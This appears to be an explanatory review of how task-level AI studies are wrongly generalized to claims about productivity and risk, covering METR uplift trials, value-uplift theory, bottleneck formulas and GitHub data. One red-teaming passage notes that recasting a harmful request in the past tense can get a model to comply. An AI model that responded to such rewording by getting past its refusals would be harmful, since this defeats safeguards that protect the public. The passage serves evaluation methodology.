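# From Task-Level AI Studies to System-Level Conclusions: Errors of Level in Productivity Research and Risk Assessment

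## Task-level evidence and system-level claims

Most of the evidence about how AI affects work and safety comes from studies of tasks. Researchers give programmers a coding assistant and time them, set a model a few hundred exam questions, or spend a week trying to trick a chatbot into explaining how to make a poison. In a task-level study, the unit of measurement is a single task, or one person or model doing it. Readers usually want to know whether a firm will make more money, an economy will grow faster, or a new model makes a terrorist attack more likely. Answers to these questions are system-level claims, which concern a larger whole such as a product, a firm, a market, an economy or a society's exposure to a risk.

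Moving from task-level findings to system-level conclusions requires an argument, which people often leave out. A level-of-analysis error is treating a finding at one level as a finding at another without evidence for the step between them. A bridge is whatever justifies that step, either evidence or an openly stated assumption. Sociologists and epidemiologists were debating this problem decades before it arose in AI research. It has become pressing for AI because important decisions now depend on task-level results. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that more than 100 experts helped to produce, notes that companies and governments rely partly on tests of models when making decisions about their release.

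### Three kinds of task-level study

Uplift is how much better or faster people do something with AI than without it. Researchers measure it with an uplift trial, a randomized controlled trial (RCT) in which they randomly assign who gets the AI or which tasks people may use it for. People who choose to use AI may be keener or better at the job than people who don't. Random assignment evens out such differences on average, so any remaining gap between the groups is probably the effect of AI.

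METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reports two such trials with experienced open-source programmers. The programmers listed tasks they planned to do in their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each task. With the tools of early 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The confidence interval, roughly the range of effects that fit the data, ran from 2% to 39% longer. METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. The ten programmers returning from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, and the newcomers took 4% less, though both confidence intervals included zero. METR considers these newer figures unreliable because some programmers refused to join rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. The trial therefore probably missed the people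 and tasks that AI helps most.

An uplift figure also depends on which tools the comparison group has. A programmer without an AI assistant may still have a search engine and an editor that completes lines of code, and the measured uplift is the gain over those. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers who run uplift trials. The trials they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 to nearly 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Paskov and colleagues describe the result of such a trial as the effect of one model, at one point in time, for one population on one task.

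A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, usually without a human user, on a fixed set of tasks such as multiple-choice science questions, software problems or chores in a simulated office. Researchers can rerun it on the next model in an afternoon, whereas a new uplift trial requires recruiting participants again. But the evaluation is further from real use, a distance Bengio and colleagues call an evaluation gap. One of their examples is a study of language models that researchers had trained further to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories, yet they scored about as well on standard tests as more reliable models.

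Red-teaming means deliberately trying to make a model or system fail or misbehave in order to find its weaknesses. Unlike a fixed test, it lets testers adapt. If a model refuses a harmful request, they can reword it, and researchers have found that putting the request in the past tense can be enough to get an answer. One successful attack proves that a failure is possible, but not how often it happens in ordinary use or how much damage follows. Finding no failures shows even less, because results vary with who is on the team, how many rounds of attack they get and what tools the model can use. Bengio and colleagues state explicitly that a failure to find risks does not mean the risks are low.

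### The levels, from task to society

Task-level results can feed claims at several heights. The table gives the levels in order, with an invented claim for each.

| Level | Example of a claim at this level |
|---|---|
| Task | The assistant cuts the time needed to write a software test by a third. |
| Worker | A programmer with the assistant gets more done in a week. |
| Product or team | The team releases its app sooner, with no more faults than before. |
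| Firm | The company earns more per employee. |
| Market or economy | National output per hour grows faster. |
| Society-wide risk | A crippling cyberattack becomes more likely. |

Each row depends on facts that the row above it leaves out. For example, the programmer's week includes meetings, the app has to get through review, and the company has to find customers for it. Society-wide risk comes last because it depends on all the other rows and on the behavior of attackers, defenders and institutions. Bengio and colleagues use the usual definition of risk, which combines the probability of a harm with its severity. A test of a model measures neither directly. People making claims about catastrophe can skip several rows, for instance by inferring the odds of a pandemic from a model's score on virology questions.

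### Two problems that are not errors of level

A study can mislead without any change of level, for example when its result holds for the people in it but not for others. This is a problem of external validity, the extent to which an effect carries over to different people, contexts and outcomes. One researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed wanted to study AI in legal work but recruited law students because practicing lawyers cost too much. If AI helps students more than it helps lawyers, the result will not transfer, even though both groups are individuals doing legal tasks.

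The other problem is construct validity, which is whether what a study does and measures matches the concept it is meant to study. For example, models may pass a multiple-choice test labeled "medical reasoning" by using shortcuts in how the answers are worded. The score is then not a valid measure of medical reasoning, even for the model that took the test.

Suppose that in a trial, AI cuts the time practicing lawyers take to draft a contract by 30%. The measure of drafting time is accurate, and the result holds in every country where the trial is repeated. Someone who concludes that law firms will be 30% more profitable has still made a level-of-analysis error. One could stretch the term "external validity" to cover this error, since profit is a different outcome from drafting time, but the remedies differ. Trials with more lawyers could fix a problem of transfer between people, but however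 many were run, they would not show what happens to fees when every firm drafts faster.

### Composition, division and their statistical relatives

The fallacy of composition is inferring that a whole has a property because its parts have it. A spectator who stands up at a football match sees better, but it does not follow that everyone would see better if everyone stood. The fallacy of division is the reverse, inferring that the parts have a property because the whole has it. An example is concluding that a supermarket branch must make a profit because the chain does. In AI research, the same mistake would be concluding from flat national productivity figures that AI can't be helping anybody with their work.

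Some inferences from parts to wholes are sound. If every part of a bicycle gets lighter, the bicycle gets lighter, because weights add up. Other effects don't add up this way. A spectator at a football match can see better by standing up, but that gain disappears if everyone stands. With a new technology, it is often unclear whether the effects add up.

Similar mistakes occur with correlations. The ecological fallacy is drawing conclusions about individuals from patterns among groups ("ecological" here refers to data on areas or groups). W. S. Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) gave the classic demonstration, using the 1930 US census to study illiteracy among immigrants. Among individuals, the correlation between being born abroad and being illiterate was weak but positive, at 0.118 on a scale from −1 to 1. Across states it was −0.526, so states with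 more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy, and across the nine large census divisions it was −0.619. Later researchers found a mistake in the state data and corrected that figure to −0.46. The correlation was negative at the group level because immigrants had tended to settle in states where the native-born population was more literate.

Robinson also worked out how the correlations at the two levels relate:

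r_e = k₁r − k₂r_w

Here r_e is the correlation across areas, r is the correlation among all individuals, and r_w is the average correlation among individuals within each area. The weights k₁ and k₂ depend on how strongly the two traits cluster by area. Deriving r from r_e, or r_e from r, therefore requires knowing how people are distributed across areas and how the traits correlate within each area. This additional knowledge is a bridge between the two levels, and in this case it can be written into an equation. Robinson concluded that group correlations cannot substitute for individual ones.

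The atomistic fallacy is the same mistake in the upward direction. It means drawing conclusions about groups from patterns among individuals. Diez Roux (2002) illustrates it in *A glossary for multilevel analysis* with income and heart disease. A study of individuals may find that people with higher incomes die of heart disease less often, but it does not follow that countries have fewer such deaths as they get richer. Across countries, the relation may run the opposite way. Most level-of-analysis errors about AI go in this upward direction, because individual users and single models are much easier to study than firms or societies.

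### Why a whole can differ from its parts

Sometimes a study covers only some parts of the system. If AI halves the time a programmer spends on tasks that fill a fifth of the week, it saves 10% of the week, even though a trial of those tasks would show a 50% saving. Omissions matter for safety as well. One researcher told Paskov and colleagues that trials on misuse have to restrict the routes a would-be attacker can take, or they could not study anything at all. Finding no uplift on one route therefore doesn't rule out uplift on the others.

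The parts may also depend on each other. A person's risk of catching a sexually transmitted infection, to take an example from the epidemiology paper *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables*, depends on that person's own behavior and also on how common the infection is in the population. Two people who behave identically can face very different risks. (Dependence can even disturb a trial from inside, through what statisticians call interference, when one participant's treatment affects another's outcome.)

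Dependence between failures matters a great deal when many organizations use the same AI model. In a hypothetical case, ten hospitals each use triage software that fails on one day in a hundred. If they use ten unrelated systems that fail independently, the chance that all ten fail on a given day is 0.01 to the tenth power, which is effectively zero. If they all use one model that fails everywhere at once, all ten fail together three or four times a year. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, so testing the software at any single hospital could not distinguish them. Shared failure is a real concern because, as Bengio and colleagues point out, a small number of models now underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education, and even models from separate developers may share weaknesses.

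A short trial with a few dozen participants cannot show how other people will respond to AI use, because the group is too small to provoke a response. For example, a job applicant who polishes a cover letter with AI may get more interviews. Once most applicants do it, employers stop giving cover letters much weight, and there are no more jobs than before. In computer security, defenders can respond too. If AI helps attackers find a flaw, the software's makers may also find it and repair it.

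In *AI and productivity* (2026), the economist Tera Allas arranged several of these mechanisms into a "ladder of leakage", the points at which time saved on tasks fails to become productivity. The worker's saved time turns into slack. The team keeps its old roles and working patterns. The gains are too small or scattered for a department to change its staffing or hours, and the firm leaves its budgets unchanged. In the market, customers are slow to switch to the more productive firm. In the economy as a whole, activity shifts toward sectors where productivity grows slowly, an effect called Baumol's disease. Allas thinks the remedy at every level is reallocation, or actively moving time, money and people to more valuable work. The list is useful for finding where gains might be lost, but Allas does not estimate how much is lost at each level, and the list leaves out any gains that could arise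 beyond individual tasks.

Errors of level can just as easily make an effect look too small. METR's second trial probably underestimated how much time AI saves, because it missed the tasks on which AI saves the most, and a red team that finds nothing may leave its client much too confident. Small gains can also compound. If a process has ten steps, each of which succeeds 90% of the time independently of the others, the whole process works about 35% of the time. If AI raises the success rate of every step to 99%, the whole process works about 90% of the time, but someone who tested a single step would see an improvement of only nine percentage points.

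## Time saved on tasks and value gained

The next level above the task is the person doing it. Even when we know how much of a person's week AI saves, the value of their output is hard to predict, because people change what they work on when they have a new tool. Value uplift is the increase in the value of a person's output after they have changed which tasks they do. Employers mostly care about this figure, but timing tasks does not measure it directly.

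### Three measures of uplift

In May 2026, two economists at METR showed how time savings can set limits on value uplift. Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, compare a person's old tasks, the ones they would do in a typical day without AI, with their new tasks, the ones they choose once AI is available. This gives three measures:

- Uplift on old tasks is the time the old tasks take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
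- Uplift on new tasks is the time the new tasks would take without AI, divided by the time they take with it.
- Value uplift is the value of the new tasks divided by the value of the old ones, for the same hours of work.

Under certain assumptions, the three always fall in the same order:

uplift on old tasks ≤ value uplift ≤ uplift on new tasks

METR gives the example of a software engineer who spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code), each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't change the time a document takes. The engineer still spends four hours on each kind of work, and now produces four documents and eight pull requests.

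The old tasks took 8 hours without AI and would take 4 + 2 = 6 hours with it, so the uplift on old tasks is 8/6, or 33%. The new tasks take 8 hours with AI and would take 4 + 8 = 12 hours without it, so the uplift on new tasks is 12/8, or 50%. Calculating value uplift requires a formula for the value of the work, which in this example is the square root of the product of the number of documents and the number of pull requests. This formula makes a balanced mix worth more than a lopsided one. Value rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(4 × 8) ≈ 5.66, a gain of 41%.

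The old-task measure understates the 41% gain because it leaves out the benefit of shifting toward pull requests, which AI has made faster to produce. With the old one-to-one mix, the engineer could have used AI to complete 5⅓ documents and 5⅓ pull requests in the day, worth 33% more than before. The new-task measure overstates the gain because it counts the 12 hours that four documents and eight pull requests would take without AI, and an engineer without AI would not choose that mix. About 5.66 of each would be just as valuable and take only 11.3 hours without AI, which is 41% more than the 8-hour day.

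Larger speedups widen the gaps between the measures. If a pull request took five hours before AI and takes one hour now, the same value formula gives an uplift of 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks.

### Price indices and the assumptions behind the ranking

Economists face this problem when they measure inflation. When the price of beef rises, people buy more chicken. An index based on the goods they bought before the change (a Laspeyres index) therefore overstates the rise in their cost of living, and one based on the goods they buy afterward (a Paasche index) understates it. The economist A. A. Konüs showed in 1924 that, under certain conditions, the true change lies between the two. In the engineer's case, the time a task takes corresponds to the price, and AI reduces it.

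The ranking depends on the assumptions that AI makes no task slower and that people have a fixed number of hours, know how much AI speeds up each task, and divide their time to produce the most value. It also requires that doubling every kind of output doubles the value (homogeneity of degree one). This last assumption fails for a researcher whose second paper of the year matters less than the first. There is then no single value uplift, because the proportion of time AI saves in reaching the old level of value may differ from the proportion it saves in reaching the new one.

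The philosopher Toby Ord criticized Cunningham and Whitfill's assumptions about utility functions, the formulas that turn a list of completed tasks into value. According to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*, a newsletter on the economics of AI, they acknowledged the simplifications but replied that their main conclusion holds under broader assumptions. They have some mathematical support for this, since they derive a similar ranking, using differences instead of ratios, for a case where extra work brings diminishing returns and extra leisure is always worth the same.

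The 41% figure is more sensitive than the ranking to how well documents and pull requests substitute for each other. If each document were worthless without a matching pull request, the engineer would produce 5⅓ of each and gain 33%. If documents and pull requests were interchangeable, the engineer would stop writing documents, produce 16 pull requests and gain 100%.

Economists express this difference with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. It is 0 when people need the two in fixed proportions, 1 for the square-root formula, and higher when one can readily replace the other. Cunningham (2026), in *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory*, calculated how much output rises when AI makes a tenth of someone's work five times faster. The gain depends on the elasticity and on whether that tenth is the share of time before or after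 the person adopted AI.

| Elasticity of substitution | Gain if the share was 10% before AI | Gain if the share is 10% with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.7% | 40.0% |
| 0.5 | 12.0% | 26.2% |
| 1 | 17.5% | 17.5% |
| 2 | 40.0% | 8.7% |

Suppose an analyst sees that people using AI spend 10% of their week on work that it speeds up fivefold, and assumes the share was also 10% before AI. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 2, the analyst will estimate a gain of 40% when the true gain is 8.7%. If the elasticity is 0, the analyst will estimate 8.7% when the true gain is 40%. Records of how people spent their time before and after adopting AI would help settle which case applies, but they are scarce. Anthropic's estimate for the whole economy assumes an elasticity of 1, though METR's main objection to the estimate is a different one.

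### Cadillac tasks

Value uplift can fall far below uplift on new tasks when people take up work they would not have bothered with before. METR's researchers call this work "Cadillac tasks", after Cunningham's comparison of AI less to a discount on every car than to a Cadillac for the price of a Toyota. A Toyota driver who now buys the Cadillac is better off, but by less than the old difference in price, which the driver was never willing to pay.

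Cunningham and Whitfill describe how one of them started using a coding agent to build personal apps once it could produce a working app in one attempt. Such projects once took months and now take minutes. They argue that the gain in value was modest, even though it feels enormous, because the app builder had done almost no personal programming before and so can't have thought the apps were worth much relative to the effort. They suspect that Cadillac tasks like these are common and partly explain why workers report being 2 to 10 times more productive while economic growth remains modest.

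The argument sets an upper limit on a task's value, but that limit can be high. If someone did not build an app when it would have taken three months, but builds it now that it takes an hour, the app is worth between an hour and three months of that person's time. Some tasks that people used to skip, such as checking every figure in a long report, were valuable but took too long. A log of hours saved cannot distinguish these from low-value tasks that people do only because they now take little time.

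### How well people judge their own speed

The ranking also depends on people knowing how much AI helps them. METR's first trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), gave reason to doubt that they do. The trial recruited 16 developers, who had worked on their projects for an average of five years and completed 246 real tasks of about two hours each. When developers used AI, they mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, models that are now well out of date.

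Before learning whether they could use AI on a task, the developers forecast how long it would take with and without AI. On average they expected AI to cut the time by 24%. After the study they believed it had cut the time by 20%, but it had made tasks take 19% longer. Outside experts in economics had forecast a 39% cut, and those in machine learning a 38% cut. AI did not seem to change which tasks the developers worked on, so time and value probably changed together in this trial.

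The slowdown is now out of date, and even in 2025 it was weak evidence about other settings. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict quality standards, and the developers knew them extremely well. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study*, a reanalysis, assumed that results differ between trials as much as they do in medicine and economics. Under that assumption, repeated trials of the same AI could plausibly find that tasks took anywhere from 55% less time to 193% more.

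Other research has also found a gap between believed and measured gains, though not always in the same direction. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts METR's result with an earlier trial of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Freelance programmers in that trial finished a standardized task 56% faster with the assistant but estimated their gain at about 35%. The task was small and self-contained, whereas METR's developers worked in large projects they already knew.

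People seem to overestimate how much time AI saves them on simple tasks. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,691 people on tasks such as adding two numbers or naming an Olympic medalist. People expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved 7.5, a saving that could be due to chance. They predicted their unaided times well, but with AI they expected to take 43 seconds and took 86, more than half of which they spent writing the prompt. On the easier tasks, AI made them 10 seconds slower. Using AI didn't correct their expectations, at least within a session. People first assigned to use it became more convinced that it saved time and chose it more often afterward.

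These mistakes can change the ranking of the three measures. People who overestimate AI may move toward tasks that it barely speeds up, and METR acknowledges that uplift could then be lower on new tasks than on old ones. The mistakes also make self-reports weak evidence of productivity. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a systematic review of research on coding assistants, finds that positive results are most common when studies rely on perceptions, and that objective measures and statistical tests produce more neutral and negative results.

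### Why the follow-up trial broke down

METR's second trial lost both people and tasks because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, think a pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made the problem worse. One developer avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand, for fear of having to do it without AI. Another did not complete any of the tasks for which METR had forbidden AI.

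Even the tasks that remained were hard to interpret. Developers who worked on something else while an agent ran struggled to say how long each task had taken. Some said that AI changed the quality of the finished code, or how much testing and documentation they did. Some had also begun to attempt different kinds of work, and METR notes that differences in time might therefore not match differences in value. Because developers picked tasks knowing they had an even chance of having to work without AI, they may have chosen a mix somewhere between their old tasks and their new ones, and the trial probably didn't measure uplift on either kind alone.

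Using the tasks that developers did submit, TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated a speedup of 6% overall and 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save a lot of time. For the developer whom AI seemed to help most, the estimated speedup was 25%. This supports METR's suspicion that the trial missed larger gains, but no reanalysis can measure the gains on tasks that nobody submitted.

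METR considered several new designs, including shorter and better-paid experiments and trials that assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. It has since piloted a design that gives every participant AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR randomly gave participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and eight hours to speed up a program for fine-tuning (further training) a model. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times.

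This design removes the main reason for refusing to take part, and because the researchers set the task, participants can't hold tasks back. But it measures the gain over an older model, which may be much smaller than the gain over working without AI. It also can't detect a gain or loss in value from choosing different work, because everyone does the same task.

### Asking workers about value

Researchers can also ask workers about value directly. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and company founders. The survey had one question about how much AI had increased their speed and three differently worded questions about how much it had increased the value of their work. For one of the value questions, workers estimated how many months they would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last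 month's. This measure is similar to the 11.3 hours in the engineer's example, which is the time needed to produce the same value without AI.

The median answer was 3 times for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on the question. Respondents put their value uplift at 1.3 times in March 2025 and predicted 2.5 times for March 2027.

The theory predicts a higher figure for speed than for value if people answer the speed question with their new tasks in mind. For instance, an academic might spend a tenth of the week building a website with AI, 30 times faster than by hand. If the rest of the week's work goes at normal speed, the overall speed is 0.9 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9 times normal, even if hardly anyone visits the website. METR's researchers had expected such cases to create a wider gap between speed and value than they found.

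The sample was not representative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, while its own staff and their contacts responded far more often. People who had unusual views on AI or had thought a lot about it may have been more likely to finish a long questionnaire. The answers were also not fully consistent, since two of the value questions should have produced similar figures but did not.

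METR's own employees reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR tentatively attributes this to their knowing about the earlier gap between belief and measurement and correcting for it. They may instead have overcorrected, or AI may be less useful in their jobs.

The researchers examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the value questions. They could inspect public work from two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. Two others described feats that seemed beyond what AI agents could do. A fifth appeared to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, but the researchers thought this was more a gain in speed or quantity than in value. The remaining two gave too little information to judge.

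The survey also checked these answers with a hypothetical question about giving up pay to keep AI tools for a month. The median respondent claimed to be willing to give up 29% of their salary, which seems roughly in line with a large gain in value. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because it had to estimate salaries and partly because most of the value of an employee's work goes to the employer.

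## Faster steps and finished products

Even when AI makes one person's work more valuable, the customer may not notice, because most products pass through several steps and people. A programmer writes code, a colleague reviews it, someone else tests it, and the company releases it. If AI speeds up only the writing, the other steps limit how much more the team can finish. A bottleneck is a step that AI does not speed up and that limits the output of the whole process.

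### Amdahl's law

The simplest formula for the effect of a bottleneck comes from computing. In 1967 the computer scientist Gene Amdahl argued that adding processors to a computer helps less than people might hope, because some parts of a program have to run one after another and extra processors do nothing for them. If a step takes up a share b of the total time and becomes g times faster, the speedup U of the whole process is

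U = 1 / [(1 − b) + b/g]

Suppose a team needs ten days to finish a feature and spends half of that time writing code. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, the feature takes 5 + 0.5 = 5.5 days, and the team can finish about 1.8 times as many features. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, each feature would still take five days, so faster coding can at most double the team's output.

Amdahl's law assumes that each feature needs a fixed amount of code and of everything else, even when one step gets faster. But people often respond to a faster step by doing more of it. The computer scientist John Gustafson objected in 1988 that people with more processors run bigger problems, and proposed comparing the time a bigger problem takes on the new machine with the time it would have taken on the old one. This comparison is the computing version of uplift on new tasks, and it can overstate the gain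 in value for the same reason.

### When the recipe can change

Economists use a more general formula that allows for different recipes, the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula:

U = [b g^(s−1) + (1 − b)]^(1/(s−1))

The parameter s is the elasticity of substitution between the faster step and the rest of the work. When s is 0, the formula becomes Amdahl's law. When s is exactly 1, the exponent is undefined because it requires dividing by zero, but the result approaches g^b as s approaches 1. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who has applied the formula to research at AI companies, notes that it assumes people divide their time optimally before and after they get AI. Under that assumption, the output of the faster step grows by a factor of g^s relative to the output of the other steps.

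The table shows what happens when AI makes half of the work ten times faster (b = 0.5 and g = 10). The last column gives the gain if that half took no time.

| Elasticity (s) | Output of the faster step | Output of the whole process | Share of time then spent on the faster step | Output of the whole with unlimited speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl's law) | 1.8-fold | 1.8-fold | 9% | 2-fold |
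| 0.5 | 4.8-fold | 2.3-fold | 24% | 4-fold |
| 1 | 10-fold | 3.2-fold | 50% | no limit |
| 2 | 18-fold | 5.5-fold | 91% | no limit |

With an elasticity of 0.5, a manager who counted lines of code would see output rise almost fivefold, while the team's finished work rose only 2.3-fold. Both figures are well below the tenfold speedup that a trial of coding alone would show.

Below an elasticity of 1, even an unlimited speedup gives a finite gain. The exponent s − 1 is then negative, so g^(s−1) shrinks toward zero as g grows, which leaves a ceiling of

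(1 − b)^(1/(s−1))

A finite ceiling can still be very high. If AI speeds up half of the work, the ceiling is 2-fold at an elasticity of substitution of 0, 4-fold at 0.5, and 1,024-fold at 0.9. At 1 or above there is no ceiling, because people can make up for the slow step by producing ever more with the fast one.

The fourth column suggests how to tell which row applies to a real team. The elasticity is probably below 1 if people spend a smaller share of their time on a step after AI speeds it up, and above 1 if they spend a larger share. This test can mislead if people write more code because they enjoy working with AI or their boss counts lines of code.

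### Weak links

Economists call tasks "weak links" when the elasticity of substitution between them is below 1, so plenty of one can't make up for a shortage of another. Michael Kremer explored an extreme version in his 1993 O-ring theory of economic development. The theory is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, although thousands of other parts had worked. In Kremer's model, the quality of each task multiplies the value of all the others, so one botched task can ruin the whole product. In 2011 Charles Jones used a similar idea to help explain why some countries are so much poorer than others.

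Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, applies the idea of weak links to AI. A desktop computer now has about 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times more productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, although someone still has to decide which one. Conversable Economist (2026), in *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least*, asks what people in 1970 would have predicted if they had known how cheap computing would become. Many might have expected most workers to become obsolete, yet the US economy kept growing at about 2% a year.

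Business spending on computing is some evidence that the elasticity is below 1. If computers could easily replace other inputs, their share of income should have risen as they became cheaper. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, report that this share rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s but has since fallen to 3.0%. They use an elasticity of 0.3 between tasks, partly because estimates of how easily machines replace workers are nearly always below 1. These figures are for whole industries and economies, but the steps of one production process may be easier or harder to substitute.

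Weak links can slow some effects of AI, but Jones points out that they may also bring some risks closer, because someone who wants to do damage may need to break only one link. For example, an attacker could use AI to disable a payment system without being good at running a bank.

### From lines of code to released software

Software is a good place to test these ideas because programmers leave records at almost every step. They save changes in bundles called commits, send groups of commits to colleagues for review as pull requests, and publish packaged versions for people to use, called releases. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

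The study compared three generations of AI tools. Autocomplete, which became popular in 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents, such as Claude Code in its usual mode, edit files while the developer supervises. Autonomous agents, such as OpenAI's Codex when it runs remotely, work through a whole task and submit a pull request.

Nobody assigned these tools at random, so Demirer and colleagues used a matched event study. They paired each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer who had submitted a pull request on the same date one year earlier. They tracked each developer's output for about 30 weeks, relative to that developer's own earlier average. Matching on recent activity matters because developers often try new tools when they are already busy. The researchers drew the comparison group from a year earlier because many people who seemed not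 to use AI in 2025 may have been using it privately.

Several checks support the results. Output followed the same path in both groups before adoption. The estimate for autocomplete broadly matched earlier randomized experiments. The researchers also ran the analysis on two tools without AI, to see how much of the effect came from people adopting tools in busy periods. GitHub Pro, a paid subscription, had no lasting effect. Commits rose 23% after people adopted Docker, which packages software so that it runs on different machines. Interactive AI agents raised commits by 109%, so busy periods probably explain only a small part of the gain.

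The table gives the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column adds up the three generations.

| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | Cumulative effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | about 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
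| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not estimated | about 30% |

The comparison that attracts the most attention, 180% more commits but only 30% more releases, slightly exaggerates the drop. The commit figure includes autonomous agents, while the release figure excludes them because the researchers could not isolate their contribution. Without autonomous agents, commits increase by about 145%, still nearly five times the increase in releases.

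The figure for releases is also the least reliable in the table. It covers only developers who had published a release in the weeks before adoption, a small minority of the sample. Claude Code users published 29% more releases, but the estimated increase was close to zero for GitHub's interactive agent and for Codex. A release can also contain anything from one small fix to a year of work. If AI led teams to put more improvements into each release, a count of releases would not capture that. Some of the drop in the estimated increase from commits to releases could therefore come from how the researchers measured output.

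All these figures average each developer's percentage change, which can differ from the change in total output. Suppose one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2, and another from 100 to 110. The average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more. The difference matters here because the least active quarter of developers gained 217% in commits from interactive agents, while the most active quarter gained 62%.

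### What an elasticity of 0.25 implies

To explain the drop, Demirer and colleagues built a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. If the earlier stage's output rises by a factor A and human effort stays the same, the next stage's output rises by a factor of

[θ A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (s − 1)/s

θ measures how much a stage depends on the previous stage's output. The best estimate of θ is 0.75, so a 1% increase in one stage's output initially raises the next stage's output by 0.75%. The best estimate of the elasticity s is 0.25, which means code and the human work that follows it are poor substitutes.

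The model starts with autocomplete's 228% increase in lines of code and applies the formula once for each later stage. It gives increases of about 54% for files (51% measured), 30% for commits (36% measured), 19% for pull requests (11% measured), 13% for projects (14% measured) and 9% for releases (10% measured). This is a fairly good match for a model with only two adjustable numbers.

With the same two numbers, unlimited code would raise releases by less than half a percentage point more than autocomplete did. Interactive agents had roughly twice autocomplete's effect on releases. Under the model, they appear to have done this by helping with later stages, because their effects on files, commits and pull requests were much larger than extra code alone would explain. A tool that made reviewing a little faster could therefore increase releases more than one that made writing code vastly faster.

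The elasticity of 0.25 is a rough estimate. It comes from the autocomplete data alone and assumes the same elasticity at every stage. It also assumes that developers don't move the time they save into later stages. In a process split evenly between two steps, with an elasticity of 0.25, an unlimited speedup of one step raises output by 26% if people keep spending the same time on the other. If they move all the freed time to the slow step, output rises to 2.5 times its original level. Demirer and colleagues describe the exercise as suggestive and don't present it as a measurement of how software production works.

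### More apps without more use

Released software doesn't always reach users, so Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in four online marketplaces. Monthly launches in Apple's App Store rose from between 30,000 and 50,000 in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000 in 2026. Launches in Google's Play Store partly recovered after a long decline, but they did not accelerate on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

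Use of the new apps did not grow with their number. In the Apple, Google and Chrome stores, total ratings or downloads for each month's new apps in their first three months stayed flat or fell. The share of new Apple apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

The extra apps may be worse, or people may have only so much time and attention for new ones, however good they are. The data can't distinguish these explanations. They also don't show that the extra apps are worthless, because a free app that saves a few hundred people an hour a week adds little to a store's total downloads. Good apps may also take longer than three months to spread.

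The study's GitHub data cover only public projects, and neither those data nor the app stores include the software that companies write for their own use, which is a large part of the industry. The study also had no direct measure of quality. People have adopted generative AI fastest in software, so the same percentages may not apply to law or medicine.

### A company that doubled its pull requests

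Private companies are harder to study, but *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the records of one mid-sized software firm. In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests (changes accepted into its code) per engineer within a year. The records cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

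The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate AI's contribution, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months. They estimated a gain of about 1.5-fold for AI users. The rest of the increase reached everyone at about the same time, so AI's full effect could be between 1.5-fold and 2.1-fold. Even the lower figure is uncertain, because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it, and some stricter methods gave smaller estimates.

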